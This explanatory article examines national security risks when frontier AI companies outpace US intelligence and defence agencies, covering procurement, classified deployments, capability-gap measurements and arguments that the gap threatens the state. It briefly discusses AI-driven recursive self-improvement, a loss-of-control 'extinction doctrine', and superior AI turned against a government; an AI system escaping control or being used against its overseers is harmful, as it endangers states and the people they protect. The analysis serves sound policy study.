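# National security risks when corporate AI is more capable than government AI

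## The security agencies, the AI companies and how one came to buy from the other

Private companies make the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Intelligence agencies and militaries mostly buy access to these systems instead of building their own, often from the same few firms that sell chatbots to the public. This arrangement could harm a state in several ways. A company might withhold its best system, or someone might steal it. Officials might not learn what the strongest systems can do until an adversary uses one against them. Some writers also ask whether a company, or a person inside one, could use superior AI against the government itself. Most of the recorded cases are American, and four American institutions appear in them repeatedly.

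### What the agencies do

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. NSA's *Mission & Combat Support* describes the agency's field as cryptology, the making and breaking of codes, and lists the codes that secure the country's weapons among its products. AI is relevant to both jobs because software can now transcribe and sort intercepted speech and search other software for weak points. The NSA has worked on earlier forms of AI, such as voice recognition, for decades, according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*.

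The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits and runs human sources abroad, often under cover, and its analysts write reports on what the agency learns. Much of the analysts' work is reading and drafting, which language software does well. In April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said the agency had more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). Ellis expects AI assistants to draft key judgments and check reports against the agency's standards in the coming years, and officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

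The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is the national police force and hunts foreign spies inside the United States. It leads the government's investigation of major cyberattacks, and its *Cyber Strategy* of September 2026 describes it as the only intelligence agency with broad authority over both criminal and national security threats at home. CDO Magazine's *FBI Expands AI Use Cases for Biometrics, Facial Recognition, and Investigative Support* (2026) reports that the bureau uses AI to help with face recognition, other biometric identification and deciding which leads to follow first. The bureau's public inventory listed 50 uses of AI in January 2026. By August its AI chief, Katie Noyes, put the number of approved uses at 139, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). These counts show how widely the FBI has adopted AI, but little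 about how much it depends on any one use.

The Department of Defense runs the armed forces and includes the NSA. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) finds that the military is adopting AI for recruiting, logistics, supply chains, cybersecurity, intelligence and choosing targets.

Two name changes can confuse readers of official documents. The Department of Defense now also calls itself the Department of War, a "secondary" title under an executive order (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). Since the end of September 2026, US agencies have also had orders to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". The legal definition is the same as before, so the official term covers far more than machines that surpass human minds (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

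### The technical terms

Most of the AI at issue consists of large language models, programs that take in text (and now images or sound as well) and produce more text. To train one, a company uses software that has the model predict what comes next throughout an enormous body of text. After each prediction, the software slightly adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine the model's answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training or needing the permission of the company that paid for it. The chips and the data centres that house them are usually called compute. Training a large model ties up a great deal of compute for weeks or months, while answering one question takes very little.

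A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models in existence at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in 2023 but is now far behind. Frontier companies are the firms that train such models, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). An internal model is one that a company uses itself but has not released. Its staff may work with it for months before outsiders see it, and outsiders may never see it. Some models are only partially released. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a model called Mythos Preview to only about 50 partners because, according to Harris and Cho, it was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses.

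An agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that carries out a task of many steps with little human input. It makes a plan, takes a step, reads the result and decides what to do next. Small errors can add up. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of going right, independently of the others, all 100 go right only about 37% of the time, unless the agent notices its mistakes and repairs them. Richard Carter of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, raised this worry about agents in spy agencies in the Hindustan Times article in 2025. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, but the arithmetic still explains why an intelligence service might want more reliability than an ordinary business does.

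A classified network is a government computer network, cut off from the public internet, on which officials may handle secret material. The United States has three main grades of secrecy (confidential, secret and top secret), and the Department of Defense sorts its cloud systems by "Impact Level". Level 5 is for sensitive but unclassified information, and Level 6 is for information up to secret. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) puts the limit of Level 7 at secret as well, while other accounts place it higher.

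Technicians make a commercial model available on such a network by installing a copy on servers inside it. The model can then read secret files without sending anything back to the company. Frontier companies release new models every few months, but the installed copy doesn't change until someone brings in a newer version.

### Why companies build it and the state does not

Money is a large part of why the security agencies came to buy AI from the companies. A frontier company must buy or rent computing power before it knows how good the resulting model will be, and repeat this for each new model. Sales to consumers and businesses pay for it. Anthropic's annual revenue, projected from its current sales, was $14 billion in February 2026 and more than $47 billion in May, according to the company's own figures in Harris and Cho. Its largest known defence contract had a ceiling of $200 million.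 Even if the defence department had spent all of that in one year, it would have been less than half of one percent of sales at the May rate. The department is therefore a small customer, and any leverage it has over the companies must come from other sources, chiefly the law.

The same revenue pays for people. Relatively few researchers know how to train a frontier model, and companies compete for them with salaries and shares that no civil service pay scale can match. FBI's *AI Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement from May, offered $68,545 to $97,867 a year. The job was to apply AI inside the bureau, which takes a different and less rare skill, so the comparison is loose, but it gives an idea of what the government offers. Price is also a difficulty when the government buys AI. FedScoop reported that Noyes called what the FBI pays for AI "a little steep" and said the bureau gets its models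 through cloud providers, which sell several companies' models side by side.

During the Second World War, Toh and Mullins write, government planners dictated the terms on which industry produced weapons, down to prices, wages and the allocation of scarce materials. By the end of the 1970s, and faster in the two decades after, the government was handing technology development to contractors and giving up its own capacity to build weapons, maintain them and manage their purchase. It hoped competition would make innovation cheaper and quicker. Defence budgets fell after the Cold War, the contractors merged into a handful of dominant firms, and by Toh and Mullins's account costs did not fall. Toh and Mullins argue for rebuilding public capacity, and defenders of outsourcing would describe this history more favourably, but the direction of the change is not really in dispute.

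But outsourcing is only half an explanation for AI. When a contractor builds a fighter jet, the government still decides what it wants and pays for the development. Nobody in government wrote the specification for ChatGPT. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, draws the distinction this way: security needs and federal funding drove other military technologies, whereas industry has mostly paid for AI and developed it for civilian use. The state arrived late, as one customer among many. (Public money did support a good deal of early academic research on AI. The expensive step from that research to frontier models came later, and companies took it.)

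Nuclear weapons, by contrast, began as a government project. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and a 1946 law gave a government commission ownership of the fissile material and the plants that produced it. Companies did much of the work, and the chemical firm DuPont built and operated the reactors that made the plutonium. But the government was the only buyer, and DuPont could not have kept a better bomb for itself. A frontier AI company owns its models and decides, within the law, who gets them. In 2025 Anthropic announced that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the government, was expanding access to Claude and would make advanced AI available to more than 10,000 of its staff.

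### From the first secret chatbot to the agreements of May 2026

The military began turning to commercial AI before chatbots, with Project Maven, a 2017 programme to analyse battlefield data. Language models raised a new difficulty because companies ran them on ordinary cloud services, where spy agencies could not enter classified information. The CIA set up a ChatGPT-like service in 2023, but only for unclassified work.

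After 18 months of work, Microsoft put a model based on GPT-4 onto a cloud with no internet connection in May 2024, on a network that only the US government could reach (Manson, 2024, *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*). Microsoft designed the model to read files without learning from them, so that one user's secrets would not surface in its answers to another. About 10,000 people could in theory have used it, but the intelligence agencies had yet to test and accredit the system when Microsoft announced it.

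A month later Anthropic said that it was the first AI company to deploy frontier models on the government's classified networks. Microsoft had already said that it was hosting the first major language model fully separated from the internet. Both claims can be true, because Microsoft's model was based on OpenAI's work and was still waiting for approval, while Anthropic's claim was about its own models. Modern AI reached classified networks in the middle of 2024, more than a year after GPT-4 was released to the public.

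Defence users got Claude partly through other firms. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* describes how Palantir, a data analytics company, offered it on Amazon's cloud at Impact Level 6. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that by February 2026 its uses included intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Anthropic also made government versions called Claude Gov, adjusted so that they would not refuse to handle documents with classified markings, as the public Claude might.

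Meanwhile, the Biden administration had ordered the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon to experiment more boldly and work more closely with the frontier companies, because it worried that Chinese spies and soldiers might adopt AI faster. But progress was slow. The Hindustan Times article noted in July 2025 that many agencies wanted to build their own software around the companies' chatbots, which often left them far behind the latest public models.

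The Defense Department awarded large contracts to the frontier AI companies in mid-2025. OpenAI received the first, worth $200 million, to develop prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains", DefenseScoop reported. The contract was an "other transaction" agreement, which frees the department from many of its usual purchasing rules. Bowne had urged wider use of these agreements two years earlier, after surveying and interviewing managers at AI firms. The managers found the department an attractive customer despite its procurement process. On 14 July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025), which called its policy "commercial-first", announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, mainly for work on agents.

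So far most of this had reached specialists. In December 2025 the War Department (2025) opened GenAI.mil, a website that gave its whole workforce a version of Google's Gemini for material up to Impact Level 5. Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* reports that versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed, and that more than three million people were eligible to use the site. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* counts 1.3 million users and tens of millions of prompts in five months. That averages somewhere between 15 and 75 prompts per person over the whole period, so many of those users must have used it only lightly.

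The same announcement, on 1 May 2026, extended the buying to secret work. The department had agreed with companies to bring their AI onto networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7 for "lawful operational use". News reports that day listed either seven or eight companies because Oracle joined a few hours after the rest, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) explains. The other seven were OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the chipmaker Nvidia and Reflection, a start-up that makes open models. xAI is not listed separately because it had become part of SpaceX, as the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) points out. The department described all eight as frontier AI companies, a loose use of the term, since several mainly sell chips or cloud computing.

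Anthropic, which had been on classified networks for almost two years, was missing because it had lost its place after a dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department said that a range of suppliers would keep it from becoming locked in to any one. It published little about the terms, and in July the Office of Senator Warren complained that the department had released no meaningful information about any contractual safeguards against misuse.

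## What it means for corporate AI to surpass government AI, and how to measure it

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the security agencies to close the "capability gap" between the AI available to the public and the AI available to their own staff. That comparison leaves out companies' internal models. For judging risk, it is more useful to include them and define the capability gap as the difference between what the best corporate AI can do and what the AI available to an agency can do. Corporate AI surpasses government AI when the corporate AI is more capable.

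An agency may have a contract for a model but not have the model in its hands, because it is not on the computers where the agency's analysts work.

### The parts of the gap

Part of the gap is time. An agency's total lag is the time between a company finishing a model and releasing it, plus the time from release until the agency's officials can use the model on their classified network.

The rest of the gap comes from chips and people. An agency can have the newest model but too few chips to run it for everyone who needs it. An agency with enough of both may still have staff who don't know what to ask the model, or rules that require someone to retype every result. Chips are easy to count. To measure how well people use a model, an evaluator could give the same model and task to an agency team and a skilled outside team, then compare the time they take and the mistakes they make.

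An agency builds an AI system if it trains the system itself, controls it if it decides how the system runs, and uses it if it has access. The capability gap depends mostly on which systems an agency can use. An agency that trained and controlled its own model would still be far behind if the model was weak. An agency that got every Google model on the day of release would be nearly level with the public, but it would have no say over what Google did next.

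That lack of say is dependence, a separate problem that would remain even if the gap were zero. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief data scientist for operations, writes that companies built both the data centres and the models, and that the United States is a large customer for a technology it cannot replicate or easily give up.

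The US lead over China is a separate measure because it compares the two countries' companies. In August 2026, American experts put it at six months or less, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Cipher Brief cites estimates that China's open models are three to seven months behind. If Chinese companies are six months behind American ones and an American agency is nine months behind, the agency has weaker AI than the Chinese companies, even though the US leads China.

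### What a lag in months costs

A nine-month lag can matter a lot for a technology that improves quickly, though it would hardly matter for trucks, which change little from year to year. An agency that lags a company by *L* months has the ability that the company had *L* months ago. If the ability of the best AI doubles every *d* months, the company is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/d).

For illustration, suppose the doubling time *d* is four months and the agency's lag *L* is nine months, made up of the company's three-month internal lead and six months of waiting after release. The company is then ahead by a factor of 2^(9/4), or about 4.8. If the agency learns to install each model on the day of its release, only the internal lead remains, and the factor falls to 2^(3/4), or about 1.7. The factor stays constant as long as *L* and *d* do. If progress speeds up to a doubling every two months,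 the same nine-month lag means a factor of almost 23.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the evaluator METR, provides a unit for "ability" in the formula. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is likely to succeed half the time. A factor of 4.8 could mean that the company's model succeeds half the time on 20-hour tasks and the agency's model on tasks of a little over four hours. The difference would hardly matter for a ten-minute task, since both models would nearly always succeed.

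METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 130.8 days for models since 2023 and 196.5 days for the whole series since 2019. The table applies both doubling times to the two lags from the example and to some others that are on record or that officials have set as targets.

| Lag | Factor if ability doubles every 131 days | Factor if it doubles every 197 days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 days (the Pentagon's best reported case) | 1.02 | 1.01 |
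| 30 days (the Pentagon's target) | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| 3 months (example: internal lead only) | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 9 months (example: total lag) | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| 14 months (GPT-4 to its first top-secret cloud) | 9.3 | 4.4 |

The last row covers the time from GPT-4's public release in March 2023 to Microsoft's announcement in May 2024. The actual wait was longer because accreditation had not yet been granted.

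These factors depend partly on which tasks METR uses. Its older set gave a doubling time of 165 days for models since 2023, so changing the tasks alone moved the estimate by about a fifth. METR also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the last update logged on its page is from May 2026. Nearly all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, but METR found similar exponential growth in other fields. The starting levels differed across fields, but they don't affect the factors, which depend on the doubling time.

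Progress also comes in jumps. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The horizon therefore grew by a factor of about 2.4, while the formula predicts 1.5. But METR's range for Opus 4.5 runs from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, so even if the 12 hours were exact, the true factor could be anywhere between 1.2 and 4.4. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* also warns against taking the 12 hours literally, since METR has few very long tasks. The formula is accurate enough to distinguish a trivial lag from a serious one, but probably not for much more.

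An agency's lag grows after it installs a model, because the copy on its closed network stays the same while companies release better ones. If an agency installs a model one month after its public release and replaces it six months later, its lag behind the public grows from one month to seven. At a doubling every four months, the gap grows from a factor of 1.2 to 3.4 before the next installation reduces it. Delivery time therefore measures only the agency's smallest lag, and the average lag depends just as much on how often the agency installs new models.

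### How long the agencies wait

In the Department of War's January AI strategy (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that his department could not work with models that were months or years old. He told its AI office (renamed the "Super Intelligence Office" in November; Soldier Systems, *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026) to arrange with suppliers to get the latest models within 30 days of public release. This delivery speed was to become a primary criterion for buying models.

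By August the department had put a version of a Google Gemini model into use within four days of its commercial release, a Pentagon official told the New York Times. A delay that short makes almost no difference. But the official spoke anonymously, and the article gives no other example and doesn't name the network.

OpenAI's product took much longer. ChatGPT's arrival on GenAI.mil followed a 2025 agreement, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. In June 2026, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to open there in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It opened on 31 August, after what *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) describes as months of security testing. Grok arrived the same day, and *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*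 (Vincent, 2026) calls the integration "long-anticipated".

Using this delay as *L* in the formula would be a mistake, because it measures how long one supplier waited for access. The model it eventually supplied may have been quite new, and the staff had been using Gemini since December. The two cases suggest that a supplier that already has access can update its model in days, while a new supplier needs many months to get access.

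Agencies can also cause delays themselves, as the Hindustan Times article shows with "wrappers", the in-house software around chatbots. A wrapper sits between the user and the model, and might handle log-ins, search the agency's files and add standing instructions to each question. When a better model comes out, the agency has to connect it to the wrapper and test the combination again. Wrappers are useful, though. British agencies, for example, use a program that first finds reliable documents and passes them to the model, so that it makes up less. The article also reports that some agencies are faster. One insider called the NSA a pocket of excellence, and a British source said that his country's agencies tried to be very fast followers of the frontier.

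The report about wrappers is also a year older than the claim about Gemini and concerns the spy agencies more than the Pentagon, so both may well be accurate. But GenAI.mil handles unclassified work. There is less public evidence about classified work, and it is less favorable. Much of it is about chips.

### Chips and the amount of work they do

Suppose that one chip needs a minute to transcribe and translate an hour of intercepted speech. A thousand chips then get through 60,000 hours of recordings every hour, and a hundred chips get through 6,000. The model is the same in both cases and each translation is equally good, but with a tenth of the chips about a tenth of the work gets done. (It is only "about" a tenth because a large model needs a minimum number of chips to run at all, and big installations may run more or less efficiently than small ones.)

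For some problems, the amount of work determines whether there is any result. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper by three researchers with ties to the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, gives the example of tasks where an answer is hard to find but easy to check, such as developing new methods for cracking codes. The paper argues that it may make sense for nations to try an enormous number of ideas on such tasks, since a single success is enough. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, compared with less than 10% for ten attempts.

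More chips can't fully make up for a weaker model, however. METR describes an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 with a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts would help only with the tasks that had mixed results. It is therefore better to report chips and lag as two separate numbers than to multiply them into one.

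One measure is who owns the computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) sorts the world's known AI supercomputers by owner. The private share of their total computing power rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share, which includes universities, fell from about 60% to about 15%. In March 2025, the largest public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22% of the computing power of xAI's Colossus. The computing power of the leading company machines grew 2.7 times a year and that of the leading public ones 1.9 times, so the ratio between them doubled about every two years. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of all AI supercomputers, but governments are more open about their machines than companies are, so the real public share is probably even smaller.

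Newer data from Epoch AI, a research group, support the same conclusion. By its count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates chip use rather than ownership, in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power. OpenAI used about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly 17 times as many as two years before. Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million and Anthropic about 1.2 million. All three estimates have wide error bars.

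Solstice, the US government's largest planned AI machine for science, would not match the computing power OpenAI already had in December 2025. It will have 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*. If each chip is as powerful as two to three H100s, Solstice will have between a ninth and a sixth of OpenAI's December 2025 total. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* page describes Solstice as still in the early stages of development.

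These shares of world compute mostly show who can build a frontier model. Whether an agency can use one depends on the chips it can reach from its classified networks. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies, and an agency can rent too. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute is also outside the frontier companies' hands. Using a model takes far less compute than building one and serving it to the world. OpenAI spent about half of its 2025 compute on serving roughly a billion users. At the same rate per user, the Defense Department's three million staff would need only about 2,600 H100-equivalents. That estimate is too low for a real agency, because a program that reads intercepts around the clock uses vastly more compute than a person who asks a chatbot a few questions a day.

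The main public evidence that government AI lags behind corporate AI is a single New York Times story from May 2026, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). According to current and former officials, the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion, partly for data centres that could run Nvidia's Grace Blackwell "superchip". The newest versions of ChatGPT needed this chip, and the classified networks had too few, so the CIA, the NSA and other agencies had trouble testing or using those versions. Anthropic's Mythos ran better on the new chips but also worked on the previous generation, and the White House let the NSA keep using it despite the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic.

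Money alone would not have fixed this quickly. Congress still had to approve the $9 billion, though the administration was moving $800 million from other uses in the meantime. The chips need a lot of electricity and liquid cooling. Data centres for secret work are physically separate from ordinary ones and follow stricter security rules, so a cloud company can't simply convert a commercial site. The agencies could work on some problems over their unclassified networks, but former officials said this risked exposing secrets. The NSA also needed a separate deal with OpenAI, because the company's contract with the Pentagon did not cover it.

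The officials in the story are anonymous, and a White House spokesman dismissed such leaks as selective and unverified, but he did not deny the shortage. OpenAI has used the story to argue that the government should secure compute in advance, somewhat as it stores oil in the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. OpenAI's argument adds little evidence, because it cites the same Times article and the company sells models that would run on the reserve. Generous and colleagues provide better support. Half a year before the story, they wrote that the country had little ability to use the most powerful models for a broad range of important defence needs, and they named the lack of computing infrastructure as a main reason. They also have an interest, since their paper argues for changes at the national laboratories, but they reached their conclusion independently of the story.

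### How well people use it

ExecutiveGov reports that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil at least once by the end of August 2026, up from 1.3 million at the start of May. That is fast adoption for a large bureaucracy, but the figure doesn't measure how well people use the tool.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, told the Hindustan Times that using AI as a chatbot changes little, and that the large gains come when an agency redesigns how it carries out a mission. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's work with security agencies, fears that the United States could be first to human-level AI and still lose the race to adopt it. Both work for companies that profit from adoption. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official who now works at a security firm, argues similarly in The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is the gap between a prototype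 and a tool that people trust in operations. To close that gap, the military needs clean data, clear authority and a connection to old systems not designed for AI.

This part of the gap may sometimes favour the state. Richard Carter of the Alan Turing Institute describes the engineers at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, as incredibly talented and naturally sceptical of new technology. Such a team might get more out of an older model than an average company gets out of the newest one, at least in its own speciality.

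### Four hard cases

An agency may have the same model as a company but fewer or older chips, which is close to the NSA's position in May 2026. There is then almost no gap on a task that a single copy of the model can finish, such as examining one program for weaknesses, but the gap may be tenfold if the task is to examine every program on the military's networks within days. A comparison of corporate and government AI therefore needs to specify the task.

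An agency might instead have a weaker model and secret data. Hegseth's strategy describes two decades of data from military and intelligence operations as an American advantage that no other military can replicate. With a year-old model and the right intercepts, an analyst can answer questions about a foreign army that no company could answer with any model. It would be odd to call the company's AI less capable for that reason, so the definition should be applied by giving both models the same material and comparing the results. By that measure the company's AI is still ahead, although the agency knows more. Secret data also helps much less where the material is open to everyone, as with mathematics or the code of widely used software. And as the strategy acknowledges, the data is worthless if the department's staff can't access it.

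The size of the gap depends on whether unreleased models count. If the yardstick is public release, as in the president's memorandum, the gap is zero once agencies have what the public has. Under the fuller definition, the gap is as large as the company's internal lead, which an agency may be unable to measure. Some officials now see some models before the public does, because a voluntary scheme has given the government 30 days to review frontier models before their release since June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. In August, a senior NSA official said that the agency wanted access to "all" models, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. An agency that tests a model learns more about the gap but doesn't narrow it, because the right to test a model doesn't include the right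 to use it for missions.

In the last case, the company is willing to sell but the government refuses to buy. The Pentagon banned Anthropic's products early in 2026 and soon found, according to the Times, that it had shut itself out of what might be the most powerful new cyberweapon in history. The NSA could still use Mythos on an "experimental" basis, and one recently departed official said that stopping this use would have been "unilateral disarmament". But in June, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that some of the agency had lost the newest version. This counts as a capability gap because the definition covers what an agency has, regardless of why. The size of the gap is the banned model's lead over the best permitted one. If the permitted model is two months behind, METR's faster doubling time gives a factor of about 1.4.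 If a rival company has caught up, the ban creates no gap. Pentagon officials say that the military has kept immediate access to the world's most advanced AI despite the ban. For finding software vulnerabilities, that is true only if one of the permitted models is as good as Mythos.

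## The argument that the gap endangers the state

Many public bodies have weaker AI than the frontier companies, and in most cases this endangers nobody. For the capability gap at the intelligence and defence agencies to threaten the state itself, four claims must all be true:

1. The gap will last or widen.
2. Superior AI gives decisive advantages in work on which the state's survival depends.
3. The state cannot borrow, compel or counter that AI in time.
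4. Whoever holds it may refuse it to the state, hide it, lose it or turn it against the state.

The ideas of a lasting lead and a decisive advantage also appear in a debate about countries. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps, including one it calls the "dominance doctrine". Supporters of this doctrine expect that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else, and they usually have the United States or China in mind. The argument about the gap applies the same reasoning to a company, which differs a good deal from a country because it has no army and operates under some state's laws.

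### What "existential" can mean

In writing on AI risk, "existential" usually refers to threats to humanity. The camp that Amadori and colleagues call the "extinction doctrine" expects people to lose control of an AI far more capable than they are, and then to die out or lose their power for good. An existential threat to a state is one that could end the government's ability to rule and defend its territory. A state can end while its people survive, as Poland's did in 1795, when Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up the last of its territory. There was no independent Polish state for the next 123 years.

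A government can also suffer serious harm without being close to collapse. If a foreign service reads its diplomats' messages, its courts still sit and its army still takes orders. The threat becomes existential when officials can no longer enforce their decisions at home or keep a foreign power from imposing its decisions on them. The four claims are about how the gap could lead to that kind of loss. Human extinction is relevant mainly because a company could lose control of its AI. Closing the gap would not remove that danger, since an agency could lose control of an equally capable system.

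### Whether the gap will last

The gap could last, the argument goes, because company staff use their best model, often an internal one, to write training software, run experiments and choose what to try next. If this helps, the next model arrives sooner and can do more of the same work. An agency that waits for the released version takes no part in this process.

Models have become much better at such work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which models must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the benchmark fifteen months later. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an Anthropic test that used difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's choice of next step matched the human researcher's 51% of the time in November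 2025 and 64% in April 2026. According to a securities filing, Claude was writing more than 90% of Anthropic's code by September. The company also estimated, from ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of its research and development work under human supervision in August, up from less than 1% in February.

These figures measure Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the company moves as a result. METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, tried to measure that speedup. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that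 METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. In informal polls, Anthropic employees guessed that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these guesses as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

Because of the acceleration, each month of delay now leaves an agency further behind. If Anthropic's progress is typical of the frontier, a nine-month lag now puts an agency as far behind on benchmarks as a lag of about 17 months would have at the old pace. METR's interval gives a range of roughly 14 to 25 months.

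An outsider might not have noticed the change. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models count too. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor.)

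Another kind of evidence is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first large stage of its training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the latest models. Using OpenAI's data, METR calculated in November 2026 that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as compute grows, would suggest a slowdown.

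The factor of seven overstates how much AI progress as a whole has sped up. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because the gains of that period came from later stages of training. The comparison therefore starts from an unusually slow period. The factor is also weak evidence for the feedback loop, because OpenAI credits the steep improvement mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks that AI-driven research could bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

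Some critics doubt that benchmarks show how useful the models are. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's chart suggests. Naam has little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. Still, if he is right, the company's practical lead over an agency is smaller than its lead on benchmarks.

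Faster progress also doesn't lengthen a lead by itself. Amadori and colleagues describe the belief that once AI does the research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow. But if a company's speed depends only on how good its own AI is, a rival three months behind will pass through every stage as quickly as the leader did, three months later. The gap in ability will grow, but the lead will still be three months. It will lengthen only if the leader has something the rival can't get, such as more chips or a method that stays secret.

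The main objection to the claim that the gap will last is that methods rarely stay secret for long. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) note in *AI and the Future of National Security* that the 2026 Stanford AI Index put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at about 3 points, down from 17 in 2023. Generous and colleagues also consider open models not far behind those of the leading companies. An agency can install an open model without anyone's permission. If it has enough chips, it therefore need never be much further behind the leading companies than the best open model's lag plus the time it takes to install that model.

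But criminals and foreign services also benefit as abilities spread, and an agency that installs models slowly can fall behind them too. The objection gives good reason to think that no single company will stay far ahead of its rivals, but much less reason to think that the agencies will catch up, since that depends on how quickly they install new models.

### What superior AI would change in intelligence, policing and war

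In signals intelligence, a better model would get more out of each intercepted message, but a company doesn't have the messages. It could compete more easily on codebreaking and other problems whose answers are easy to check. In a comparison by Generous and colleagues, a team of half a dozen human experts, each paid $20,000 a month, might have one promising idea a year, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars. AI agents can generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars, or roughly 30 cents each. An agent's idea could therefore be about three million times less likely to work than the experts' and still be worth its price. Whoever has the best model and the most chips might find a weakness before the NSA does, even without secret data.

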